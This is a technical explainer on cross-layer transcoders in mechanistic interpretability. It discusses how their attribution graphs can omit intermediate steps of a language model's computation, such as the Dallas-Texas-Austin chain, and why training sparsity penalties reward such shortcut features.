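# Shortcut features in cross-layer transcoders: when a replacement model skips the network's intermediate steps

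## What is a cross-layer transcoder, and how is a circuit read from it?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a sparse model that researchers train to imitate part of a language model so they can follow the language model's computation step by step. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts and connections that people can understand. In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out the method in full and used it to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model gets from a prompt to its next word. An attribution graph describes the CLT rather than the network itself, so if the CLT reaches the right output by a shorter route, the graph omits a step that the network took. How far to trust an arrow in the graph depends on where the CLT reads, where it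 may write, what its training rewards, and how the arrow's weight is calculated.

### The residual stream, MLPs and features

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one long vector of numbers for each. Every layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds something:

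$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} = x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell} + \text{Attention}^{\ell}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell})$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Because the blocks only add to it, the vector at any depth equals the token's starting embedding plus everything earlier blocks have written. If layer 5 writes a vector that represents "Texas", layer 20 can still read it even if layers 6 to 19 do nothing with it.

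An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. The nonlinearity lets a layer detect a conjunction, such as "Texas" together with "someone is asking for a capital", which a linear map cannot do. It also makes it hard to trace how an input affects the output, because the effect of one input depends on all the others.

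Neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual account of this, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second, much wider model whose units, called features, are rarely active and ideally active for one reason each. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example from the first MLP of GPT-2 small. The tokens that activate this feature most strongly include "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it seems to detect European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

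### One transcoder per layer

The surname feature came from a transcoder. Two earlier groups had proposed transcoders but hadn't pursued them. Dunefsky and colleagues built them for models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and worked out how to trace circuits with them.

A transcoder takes the input of one MLP and predicts that MLP's output. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. A feature's activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the input, plus a bias, with negative values set to zero. The prediction is the sum of all decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus another bias. Training minimises the squared error between the prediction and the real output, plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most features at zero on any one token.

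The older tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns to reconstruct an activation from itself. It can show that "Texas" is present in the stream but not how an MLP turned "Texas" into "Austin". A transcoder takes over the MLP's own job, and so the awkward nonlinearity ends up inside the features, where a researcher can look at it one feature at a time. Between two features on the same token everything is then linear, and the direct contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is a simple product:

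$$\text{contribution} = a_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_s$ is its decoder vector, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of the later feature. Only $a_s$ changes between prompts, because the dot product of $d_s$ and $e_t$ is fixed.

Researchers can train one such transcoder for each layer and chain these per-layer transcoders (PLTs) together to follow a whole computation.

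### Why researchers let features write to later layers

In a chain of PLTs, nearly the same feature appears at many layers, and each copy adds a node to the diagram. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, offered two explanations. A feature may stay in the residual stream across many layers, so that each per-layer dictionary learns it again. Or several layers may build one feature jointly, which is called cross-layer superposition. Since all layers add to the same stream, two neighbouring layers can behave almost like parallel branches of one larger layer, each supplying part of the feature.

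In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features combine over the course of two MLPs into a third, and all three then persist. A separate dictionary at each layer yields 13 nodes and many arrows, most of which represent only a feature causing itself one layer later. An ideal account has three nodes. Lindsey and colleagues proposed to achieve this by having each feature read at a single layer and write to many, and they reported preliminary experiments with models they already called cross-layer transcoders. They warned in the same note that the resulting causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

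Ameisen and colleagues later showed the benefit on a real prompt, the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The PLT graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each passing its activity to the next. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replaced the whole path. In graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to output had 3.7 steps with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT. Short paths are easier to read and less fragile, because a long path breaks if the transcoder lacks any one of its features.

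### The CLT in equations

A CLT has as many layers as the network it imitates, $L$ of them, with $N$ features in each. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$, where the features of that layer read. Their activations are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the encoder matrix, with one row per feature. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it lies above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Up to this point a PLT would look the same. The difference lies in the output. Let $y^{\ell}$ be what the network's MLP at layer $\ell$ really writes. The CLT's reconstruction of it is

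$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the decoder vectors that features reading at layer $\ell'$ use to write to the MLP output of layer $\ell$. A PLT keeps only the term with $\ell' = \ell$. In a 20-layer network, a CLT feature at layer 3 has eighteen decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 20, and they may all point in different directions. But the feature has only one activation, which is set by the residual stream at layer 3, so nothing that layers 4 to 19 compute can change it.

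Training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the squared reconstruction error, added up over layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

The second penalises active features:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The index $i$ runs over the features of a layer, and $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and $c$ sets how soon it levels off. One feature on one token therefore adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty, which approximates a count of active features. The vector $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ end to end. Its norm is the square root of the sum of their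 squared lengths, which affects how much the penalty rises when an active feature writes to one more layer.

The usual measure of this sparsity is L0, the average number of active features per token. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest CLTs have a total L0 of 88 out of 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and 235 out of 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A TopK activation sets sparsity without the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest features and sets the rest to zero, so the trainer chooses L0 directly. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared several versions on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. One version keeps 10 features in every layer, while their preferred version keeps the 360 highest-scoring features per token across all layers. The score is again activation times the norm of the joined decoder vectors. They also used a penalty to steer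 a JumpReLU model towards the same total, but it stalled at 452 features.

### CLTs that outsiders can use

Anthropic built its March 2025 CLTs for its own models, and later work outside the company relies largely on open ones. The first widely used tool for finding circuits with them was the library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues presented in *Circuit-Tracer*. Hanna and Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by two of the *Circuit Tracing* researchers. The library first supported PLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and later added support for CLTs. In a joint 2025 report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 and found that CLTs generally did better than PLTs, though not dramatically, even with roughly equal numbers of parameters.

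Most open CLTs are small because every layer needs decoders to every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the depth. Google DeepMind (2025) released its Gemma Scope 2 suite on 19 December 2025, with single-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained CLTs only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

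CLTs have since become less expensive to train. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) published a training library and used it to train a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. By September 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) could test one finding across six open CLTs from two independent training pipelines, including CLTs for two small Qwen3 models. The *circuit-tracer* download page also lists a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, and Zhuo and colleagues released one for Qwen3-8B-Base in November 2026.

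### From replacement model to attribution graph

The replacement model is the original network with its MLP outputs replaced by the CLT's reconstructions $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. It runs on any text, but not very accurately, because small errors at early layers compound in later ones. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest CLT for the 18-layer model on tokens that the network predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the network's in half the cases.

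To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a corrected version called the local replacement model. It takes the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the network's own run on that prompt and holds them fixed. It also adds back the CLT's error at every layer and token. This correction forces the output to equal the network's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. "Mechanistic faithfulness" is their term for how closely the two computations match, and they assess it by perturbing both models and comparing the downstream changes.

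The attribution graph represents this local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each token, the leftover errors, and the candidate output tokens. An edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another. With attention and normalisation fixed, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its activation before the threshold. Because attention is fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why attention moved it between those tokens.

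A full graph can have millions of edges even on a short prompt. A pruning step removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output. By default, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A person then labels the remaining features from the texts that activate them and groups similar ones together. The resulting graph is the circuit. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey and colleagues traced a path in Gemma 2 2B from Dallas to "Texas" features and then to features that promote "Austin". They also saw paths that ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

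Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes leave unexplained. Both are calculated from the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that the edges into each node sum to one. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's input that does not come from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output.

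A made-up example shows how the replacement and completeness scores differ. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from a prompt token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score is the weighted average of 0.8 (for the output, with weight 1) and 0.5 (for the feature, with weight 0.8), or about 0.67.

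### What an edge adds up

In a PLT graph, an edge from feature $s$ starts at the layer where $s$ both reads and writes. A CLT feature writes at many layers, and the edge has to cover them all. With $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and its target $t$ at a later layer $\ell_t$, the edge weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

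$W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the decoder vector with which $s$ writes to layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ carries what $s$ wrote at layer $\ell$ up to layer $\ell_t$, along the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads. Where no attention head is involved, this matrix is the identity, and the sum reduces to dot products like the one for PLTs, one for each layer from $\ell_s$ to $\ell_t - 1$. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds its graphs with a sum of the same form, also because each of those layers may influence the target.

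Suppose a feature reads at layer 2 with activation 1, and its target reads at layer 10. What the feature writes at layers 2 to 8 contributes 0.1 in total, and what it writes at layer 9 contributes 1.9. The graph shows a single edge of weight 2.0 starting at layer 2, although 95% of that effect stands in for the output of the MLP at layer 9. In the original network, layer 9 may have depended on something layer 6 computed, but the edge would look the same whether or not it did.

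CLT features often write to layers after the one they read from. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the fraction of each feature's decoder norm that goes to these later layers in open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The fraction was generally above 0.8 for features that do not closely resemble a single neuron of the network.

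## When is a direct edge from an early feature to a late result wrong?

A direct edge from an early feature to a late result is wrong if a layer in between computed something new, a later layer relied on it, and the CLT left that step out. The edge can be correct if the network has such a direct route, or if the layers in between only kept a signal strong. These cases can look identical in a CLT graph, because each edge adds up everything a feature writes at many layers.

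### Three arrangements that can give the same edge

In the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the early information A is Dallas, the intermediate quantity B is Texas, and the result C is Austin.

In a multi-step circuit, A→B→C, one layer computes B from A, and a later layer computes C from B. On a direct path, A→C, a later layer computes C from A without using B. A network can have both, and because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the two paths' contributions to C add up.

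In amplification (A→A→A), several layers write the same feature and each makes it stronger, so no new quantity is involved. Cross-layer superposition doesn't introduce a new quantity between layers either.

| What the network does | What a faithful PLT graph shows | What a CLT graph may show |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers strengthen A before it produces C | A→A→A→C | A→C |
| Multi-step circuit | A→B→C | A→B→C, A→C, or both |
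| Direct path only | A→C | A→C |
| Direct path beside a multi-step circuit | A→B→C and A→C | both, or A→C alone |

An edge A→C in a CLT graph is not enough to show whether the edge is wrong. It is wrong only if the network has an intermediate step B that the edge skips. A shortcut feature is a CLT feature that causes this error by reading A at an early layer and writing C into the MLP output of a later layer, even though the network computed C from B. The term does not cover direct paths from A to C that exist in the network itself.

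The error can also be partial. Suppose, in a simplified linear case, that on every text the network computes

$$B = \gamma A, \qquad C = \alpha A + \beta B = (\alpha + \beta\gamma)\,A$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the direct path and $\beta\gamma$ is the strength of the chain through B. A CLT can produce the same C with a direct edge of weight $\alpha + \theta\beta\gamma$ and a chain of weight $(1-\theta)\beta\gamma$, for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The graph matches the network at $\theta = 0$, but at $\theta = 1$ the CLT produces C without using B.

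Suppose the network has a direct path of 0.2 and a chain of 0.8. With $\theta = 0.5$, the graph shows a direct edge of 0.6 and a chain of 0.4. A different network, with a direct path of 0.6 and a chain of 0.4, would produce the same graph if the CLT copied it perfectly. Reconstruction error doesn't distinguish the two networks, because C is the same in both on every text. C differs only when B changes and A does not, for instance when a researcher overwrites B inside the network.

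A graph that contains the intermediate step may still understate it. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in their 18-layer model. One route in the CLT graph leads from "Michael Jordan" features through basketball features to the word "basketball", and other edges lead directly from "Michael Jordan" to that word. They interpret the direct edges as attention heads acting alone, with no further MLP involved, and note that this is consistent with earlier research, so at least part of the direct path is probably real. But "no further MLP" describes the replacement model, where the later decoders of a "Michael Jordan" feature stand in for the outputs of later MLPs. The direct edge includes whatever those decoders write.

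### Why amplification is common

Writing the same information at several layers keeps it from fading as the residual stream grows. In many language models, including the 18-layer one, the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer. Each block divides the stream by its size before reading it, so information that stays the same size becomes a smaller share of what the block reads. If "Copenhagen" has length 1 in a stream of length 10, its share is a tenth. Once the stream has grown to length 40, that share drops to a fortieth, unless later layers have kept it at a tenth by raising "Copenhagen" to length 4. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a single CLT feature can do all of this repeated writing.

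In their 2024 note, Lindsey and colleagues described the advantage of crosscoders as being able to "hop back". If a feature at layer 10 responds to something that a layer-1 feature writes there, a researcher can credit the layer-1 feature directly and ignore the copies in between. But the same hop will skip a different intermediate step as easily as it skips a copy.

Lindsey and colleagues observed features that grow steadily over several layers. They found this growth consistent with cross-layer superposition, but also with one layer producing a feature and the next amplifying it. In the second case the later layer depends on the earlier one, and a CLT that merges them drops this dependence. Strictly, this departs from the network's causal structure, but a reader loses little because every node on the lost path would have had the same label.

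### Copenhagen and Denmark

In the PLT graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark, a path of seven Copenhagen steps is amplification, so the CLT's folding of it into layer-1 features looks harmless. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw a set of Copenhagen features in the same graph activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep activating each other. Folding may lose this interaction.

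The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. A Copenhagen feature at layer 1 can write more "Copenhagen" into layer 10, but its activation is fixed at layer 1, so the amount it writes can't depend on any "Denmark" computed in between. If later Copenhagen activity in the network does depend on Denmark, the CLT reproduces the right amount of activity but leaves out Denmark as a cause.

Ameisen and colleagues count this as mechanistic unfaithfulness only "to the extent this dynamic is also present in the underlying model". The condition is needed because the evidence for the exchange comes from PLTs, which are also trained substitutes. A PLT can't skip an MLP's output, but it can compute that output from a different part of the input than the MLP used. For example, because Copenhagen and Denmark often occur together in text, an encoder at layer 10 could learn to respond to "Denmark" even if the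 real MLP at that layer uses only "Copenhagen".

The average path lengths, 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs, don't settle the matter either, because Ameisen and colleagues don't state outright whether these numbers describe this one analogy or an average over a dataset of pretraining prompts. They appear beside links to the CLT and PLT graphs of the analogy, just below a plot of the influence of paths of each length, averaged over the dataset. They more likely describe the two linked graphs, since a similar table further on gives completeness and replacement scores for individual graphs.

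Ameisen and colleagues measure a path's influence by multiplying the edge weights along it, after rescaling them as they do for the replacement score. Merging a run of Copenhagen features into one node shortens influential paths, and so does leaving out Denmark. The 1.4-step difference in average path length doesn't separate these two effects, so a short average path could mean that the CLT is working well or that it is skipping steps.

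### Does the intermediate quantity have its own direction?

One way to distinguish amplification from a multi-step circuit is to compare the direction that the earlier layer writes into the residual stream with the direction of the final result. If the two are largely orthogonal, the earlier layer wrote an intermediate quantity in a different subspace rather than simply adding to the result. A later layer then had to read and transform that quantity. This test is clear-cut in a small Boolean network designed so that every quantity has its own direction.

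Copenhagen and Denmark are a harder case because the concepts are related, and a network may well give them overlapping directions. Ameisen and colleagues report no angle between them, so suppose their cosine similarity is 0.6. A layer that writes one unit of "Denmark" then also adds 0.6 units along "Copenhagen", so by that measure it seems to amplify the city even if it only looked up the country. Yet 64% of the squared length of what it wrote ($1 - 0.6^2$) lies outside the Copenhagen direction. The criterion has no cut-off for such a mixture. Overlap therefore doesn't rule out a separate step, though clear orthogonality is evidence of one.

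The conclusion also depends on which two features one compares. The disputed part of the PLT graph runs from Copenhagen to Denmark and back to Copenhagen. Someone who compared only the first and last features would find much the same direction in both and conclude that the layers had amplified it. A researcher can use the criterion to find the Denmark step only if they already have Denmark in mind as a candidate.

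Even orthogonality is not conclusive evidence of a new step, because one feature can change direction as it moves through the network. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a sparse model whose features read from and write to several layers at once, on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. Most of its features had more stable directions than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where they remained strong. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. In a separate experiment on the residual stream before and after an MLP, features present in both places had only weakly similar directions on average. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass many features along without any nonlinear change but in a different direction. A researcher who relied on direction alone could mistake this change for a new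 step.

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same across layers if it responds to the same texts, even if its direction changes. Comparing the texts that activate two features is a useful second check. A Denmark feature should be active on a passage about Aarhus that never mentions Copenhagen, and a Copenhagen feature should not. If so, they are different features, however much their directions overlap. Testing whether later layers use the Denmark feature requires an intervention such as ablation.

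### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Some CLT graphs keep the intermediate steps of a chain. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a CLT with 30 million features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph has a group of "Texas" features between Dallas and Austin. "Texas" features and features for saying a capital jointly promote "say Austin".

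Inhibiting the "Dallas" features in Haiku itself weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting the "Texas" features and activating "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland made Haiku answer "Sacramento". When the substitute was not a US state, some swaps required activating the substitute features more strongly to change the answer.

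Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so to intervene on one, the researchers hold the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer and let the network run normally after it. Effects on features before that layer are bound to agree with the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the effect on the model's actual output as the most important evidence. The answer "Sacramento" is such an effect, so it is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state to find the capital.

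The CLT could have produced its result without a "Texas" feature, but Ameisen and colleagues show that a single feature reading the raw inputs cannot compute some results, such as addition. A feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. If it is active on 1+4 and on 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or on 2+4, because the two pairs of sums contain the same four numbers. No such feature can detect "the sum is 5" in general, so the computation needs an intermediate step.

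The Dallas question has no such obstacle. A feature could have a weight of 1 each for Dallas, Houston and a request for a capital, with a threshold of 1.5. It would be active when the request comes with either city, and inactive when only one city or only the request is present. Once attention has brought the city and the request to the same token, this feature could write "Austin" without using "Texas". So Haiku's "Texas" features show that a CLT can preserve a step that its architecture allows it to skip.

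They don't show that it preserved all of the step. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses two-step reasoning alongside "shortcut" reasoning, meaning a direct path in the network, such as a memorised answer. A shortcut feature would look the same as such a path in a CLT graph. The swap shows that the route through Texas is strong enough to change the answer, but not how much of the direct effect belongs to Haiku. The prompt is also a chosen example. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as successes. One success shows that collapse is not inevitable, but not how often it happens.

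The best-documented graph of Gemma 2 2B with a Texas step was made with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), so it isn't a second success for CLTs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues write in the *circuit-tracer* paper that they loaded a CLT with 2.5 million features to trace the Dallas prompt. But they link to a graph on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, and the *circuit-tracer* page there lists the graph's source as Google DeepMind's PLTs. The graph's "Texas" group consists of six features on the Dallas token, at layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. We would expect this spread if the network computes "Texas" and then keeps strengthening it, so that amplification takes place inside a multi-step circuit.

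Hanna and colleagues also tested this step by multiplying the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and setting the "California" features to ten times their original value, over layers 16 to 21. For the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. This supports the view that Gemma identifies the state as an intermediate step, whichever transcoder supplied the features.

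The graph with routes straight from Dallas to Austin comes from the joint report by five organisations, in which Lindsey and colleagues don't name its transcoder type. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the Gemma graphs released with the library used the Gemma Scope transcoders, which are per-layer, so this is probably a PLT graph too. If so, the straight routes can't come from shortcut features, because a PLT feature never writes into a later layer's output. They may be a real direct path in Gemma, or a PLT error of the kind possible with Copenhagen, where a late feature has learned to respond to "Dallas" although the MLP it imitates uses "Texas".

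There is also evidence for the chain that doesn't depend on a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the city-to-capital study on the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. Neurons are part of the network, and each writes only through its own layer, so a trained dictionary could not have added this step or skipped it. The result makes a Texas step more plausible in other language models, but it doesn't show how much Haiku or Gemma uses the chain and how much it uses a direct path.

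Comparing a CLT graph with a PLT graph of the same two-hop prompt on the same network would at least show what changes with the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues link to such pairs for a sample of 16 hand-written prompts, including the Copenhagen analogy, but none of these prompts is about the capital of a city's state. The *circuit-tracer* paper links to only the one graph for Dallas. Haiku's Texas step therefore comes from a CLT graph and Gemma's from a PLT graph, and neither has a matching graph from the other kind of transcoder.

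## Why does the training objective reward skipping layers?

The training objective penalises a CLT for each active feature but penalises what the feature writes very little. A CLT that keeps the Texas step and one that skips it may reconstruct every MLP output equally well, in which case their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The CLT that skips the step usually needs fewer active features, so it has the lower loss.

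Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that common sparsity penalties can push a CLT to rewrite a chain of steps as a sum of single steps.

### Extra decoders and extra features

Only features that read at layer 1 can write to the MLP output of layer 1. A CLT therefore needs some active features at the start of the network to reconstruct the early layers.

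Suppose that by layer 2, attention has brought both "Dallas" and the request for a capital to the same token. The network then writes "Texas" at layer 6 and "Austin" at layer 10. To reproduce the output of layer 10, a CLT can activate a new feature at layer 10 that reads "Texas", which adds one to L0. It can also avoid that increase by giving a feature already active at layer 2 a decoder that writes "Austin" into layer 10.

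TopK limits the number of active features but not the number of decoders each one has. In Zhuo and colleagues' preferred version, a token has 360 slots for active features across all layers. A new feature at layer 10 takes a slot from another feature, while an extra decoder takes none. The extra decoder also helps its feature keep a slot, because a feature's score rises with the norm of its concatenated decoders. A feature that writes equally to all 36 layers scores six times as high as one that writes the same amount per layer to only one. Zhuo and colleagues cite the advantage of adding decoders over adding features to explain why the early layers of their CLT have more active features than their difficulty would suggest.

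The same holds for the JumpReLU model in that comparison. Its sparsity penalty depends only on how far the number of active features is from a target, so decoder norms don't affect it. A fixed budget of 10 features per layer changes the incentive somewhat, since a CLT can't move an unused slot from layer 10 to layer 5. But an early feature that writes "Austin" still frees a slot at layer 10 for another feature.

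The tanh penalty of Ameisen and colleagues does depend on decoder norms, so an extra decoder has a cost there. The cost is low for two reasons. First, for $N$ decoders of equal length $w$, the norm of the joined decoders is

$$\sqrt{w^2 + w^2 + \dots + w^2} = w\sqrt{N}$$

rather than $Nw$. Sixteen equal decoders count as four. The discount is even larger for a short decoder: one that is a tenth as long as the feature's first decoder raises the joined norm by only 0.5%, since $\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$. A decoder to a new layer can therefore start to grow from zero at almost no cost.

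Second, the tanh curve is nearly flat close to its ceiling, so writing to more layers barely raises the penalty of a feature that is already there. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues point out in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that the usual L1 penalty, which rises in proportion to activation, makes activations smaller than they would otherwise be. A penalty that levels off avoids most of this shrinkage, which gave Anthropic's researchers a good reason to look for one. But the same flatness makes the penalty largely insensitive to how many layers a feature writes to.

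### Two layers in numbers

Take a CLT with two layers, each of which has one vector to reconstruct. Let $c \cdot \text{norm} \cdot a$, the quantity inside the tanh, be 1 for each decoder. Assume for now that an early feature is active on exactly the tokens where a late feature would be. In units of the sparsity weight $\lambda$, the two arrangements cost

$$\text{two features: } 2\tanh(1) = 1.52, \qquad \text{one feature writing to both layers: } \tanh(\sqrt{2}) = 0.89$$

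The single feature saves 0.63, or 42% of the penalty, with the same reconstruction.

The early feature can also take over only a share $\theta$ of what the late feature writes, as in the partial errors described earlier. The penalty is then $\tanh(\sqrt{1+\theta^2}) + \tanh(1-\theta)$, which falls from 1.52 at $\theta = 0$ to 1.27 at $\theta = 0.5$ and 0.89 at $\theta = 1$. Every shift from the late feature to the early one lowers the loss, so the full shortcut has the lowest loss.

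In practice, features are probably much further along the tanh curve. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a training recipe for sparse autoencoders and crosscoders with $c = 4$, and scales the activations so that their average length is the square root of their number of dimensions, which is 50 for 2,500 dimensions. A feature that writes a vector of length 1, a fiftieth of the average, has $c \cdot \text{norm} \cdot a = 4$. If a CLT uses the same settings, a second decoder of this size adds 0.0006 to the penalty, while a second feature adds 0.9993, about 1,500 times as much.

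The flat part of the curve could also keep a CLT from learning the shortcut. Training follows the local slope of the loss, and at these settings, shifting the first tenth from the late feature to the early one lowers the loss by less than 0.001. Nearly all of the reduction comes at the end, when the late feature is almost gone, so a CLT that started from the faithful arrangement might never get that far.

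Ameisen and colleagues initialize all of a CLT's decoders from the same random range, so every feature writes to all later layers from the first step. In Anthropic's recipe, the sparsity weight then rises slowly from zero. If a CLT is trained this way, early and late features are both helping to reconstruct the later layers' outputs by the time the sparsity penalty becomes strong. The late features are easier to drop, because the early ones are also needed to reconstruct the early layers' outputs.

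### Would separate decoder norms remove the reward?

Lange and colleagues propose measuring the norm of each layer's decoder separately and adding the norms. Then $N$ equal decoders would count as $N$, the same as $N$ separate features, rather than $\sqrt{N}$. They consider this the most promising near-term experiment, but had not trained a CLT this way when they proposed it.

Anthropic's 2024 crosscoder note had already compared the two norms. Lindsey and colleagues summed the layer norms in all their experiments, although they expected readers might find the joined norm more natural. One of their reasons was that a joined norm lowers a crosscoder's loss just for spreading a feature over several layers, which would make comparisons with separate per-layer dictionaries unfair. They also noted that the joined norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total L0 of all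 layers. Five months later, the CLTs in *Circuit Tracing* used the joined norm. Lindsey and colleagues had therefore described this effect before anyone published a CLT graph, but as a problem for comparing losses rather than for tracing circuits.

The choice of norm can change which features a model learns. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues trained crosscoders jointly on a base model and its fine-tuned version to find out what fine-tuning had changed. When they summed the decoder norms of the two models, some features wrote almost entirely to one model. When they used a joined norm, no features did. This is consistent with how a sum treats short decoders. The penalty on a second decoder grows at its full rate even when that decoder is close to zero, so training removes decoders that contribute little.

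Those crosscoders used an L1 penalty, however, and CLTs usually have a tanh around the norm. If the sum goes inside the tanh, one feature that writes to both layers costs $\tanh(2) = 0.96$, which is still far below 1.52. Only a separate tanh for each layer that the feature writes to brings its cost up to that of two features:

| Share of layer 2 written by the early feature | Joined norm inside one tanh | Summed norms inside one tanh | Separate tanh for each layer |
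|---|---|---|---|
| None (two separate features) | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Half | 1.27 | 1.37 | 1.69 |
| All (one feature) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.52 |

Summing the norms inside the tanh removes only 0.08 of the shortcut's 0.63 reduction in the penalty, about an eighth. At $c \cdot \text{norm} \cdot a = 4$ it removes practically nothing, because the penalty for one feature is then almost exactly 1 under either norm. Extra decoders add little to the penalty in this range because the tanh cannot exceed 1, and summing the norms does not change that limit.

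One trial is consistent with this. In a comment on the proposal, Jakob Hansen reported that using the summed norms to train CLTs for Qwen3, with a coefficient still inside the tanh, made little difference to how L0 was spread over the layers. These were probably the CLTs for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B presented in BluelightAI's *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family*, since Hansen also posted the download link for those.

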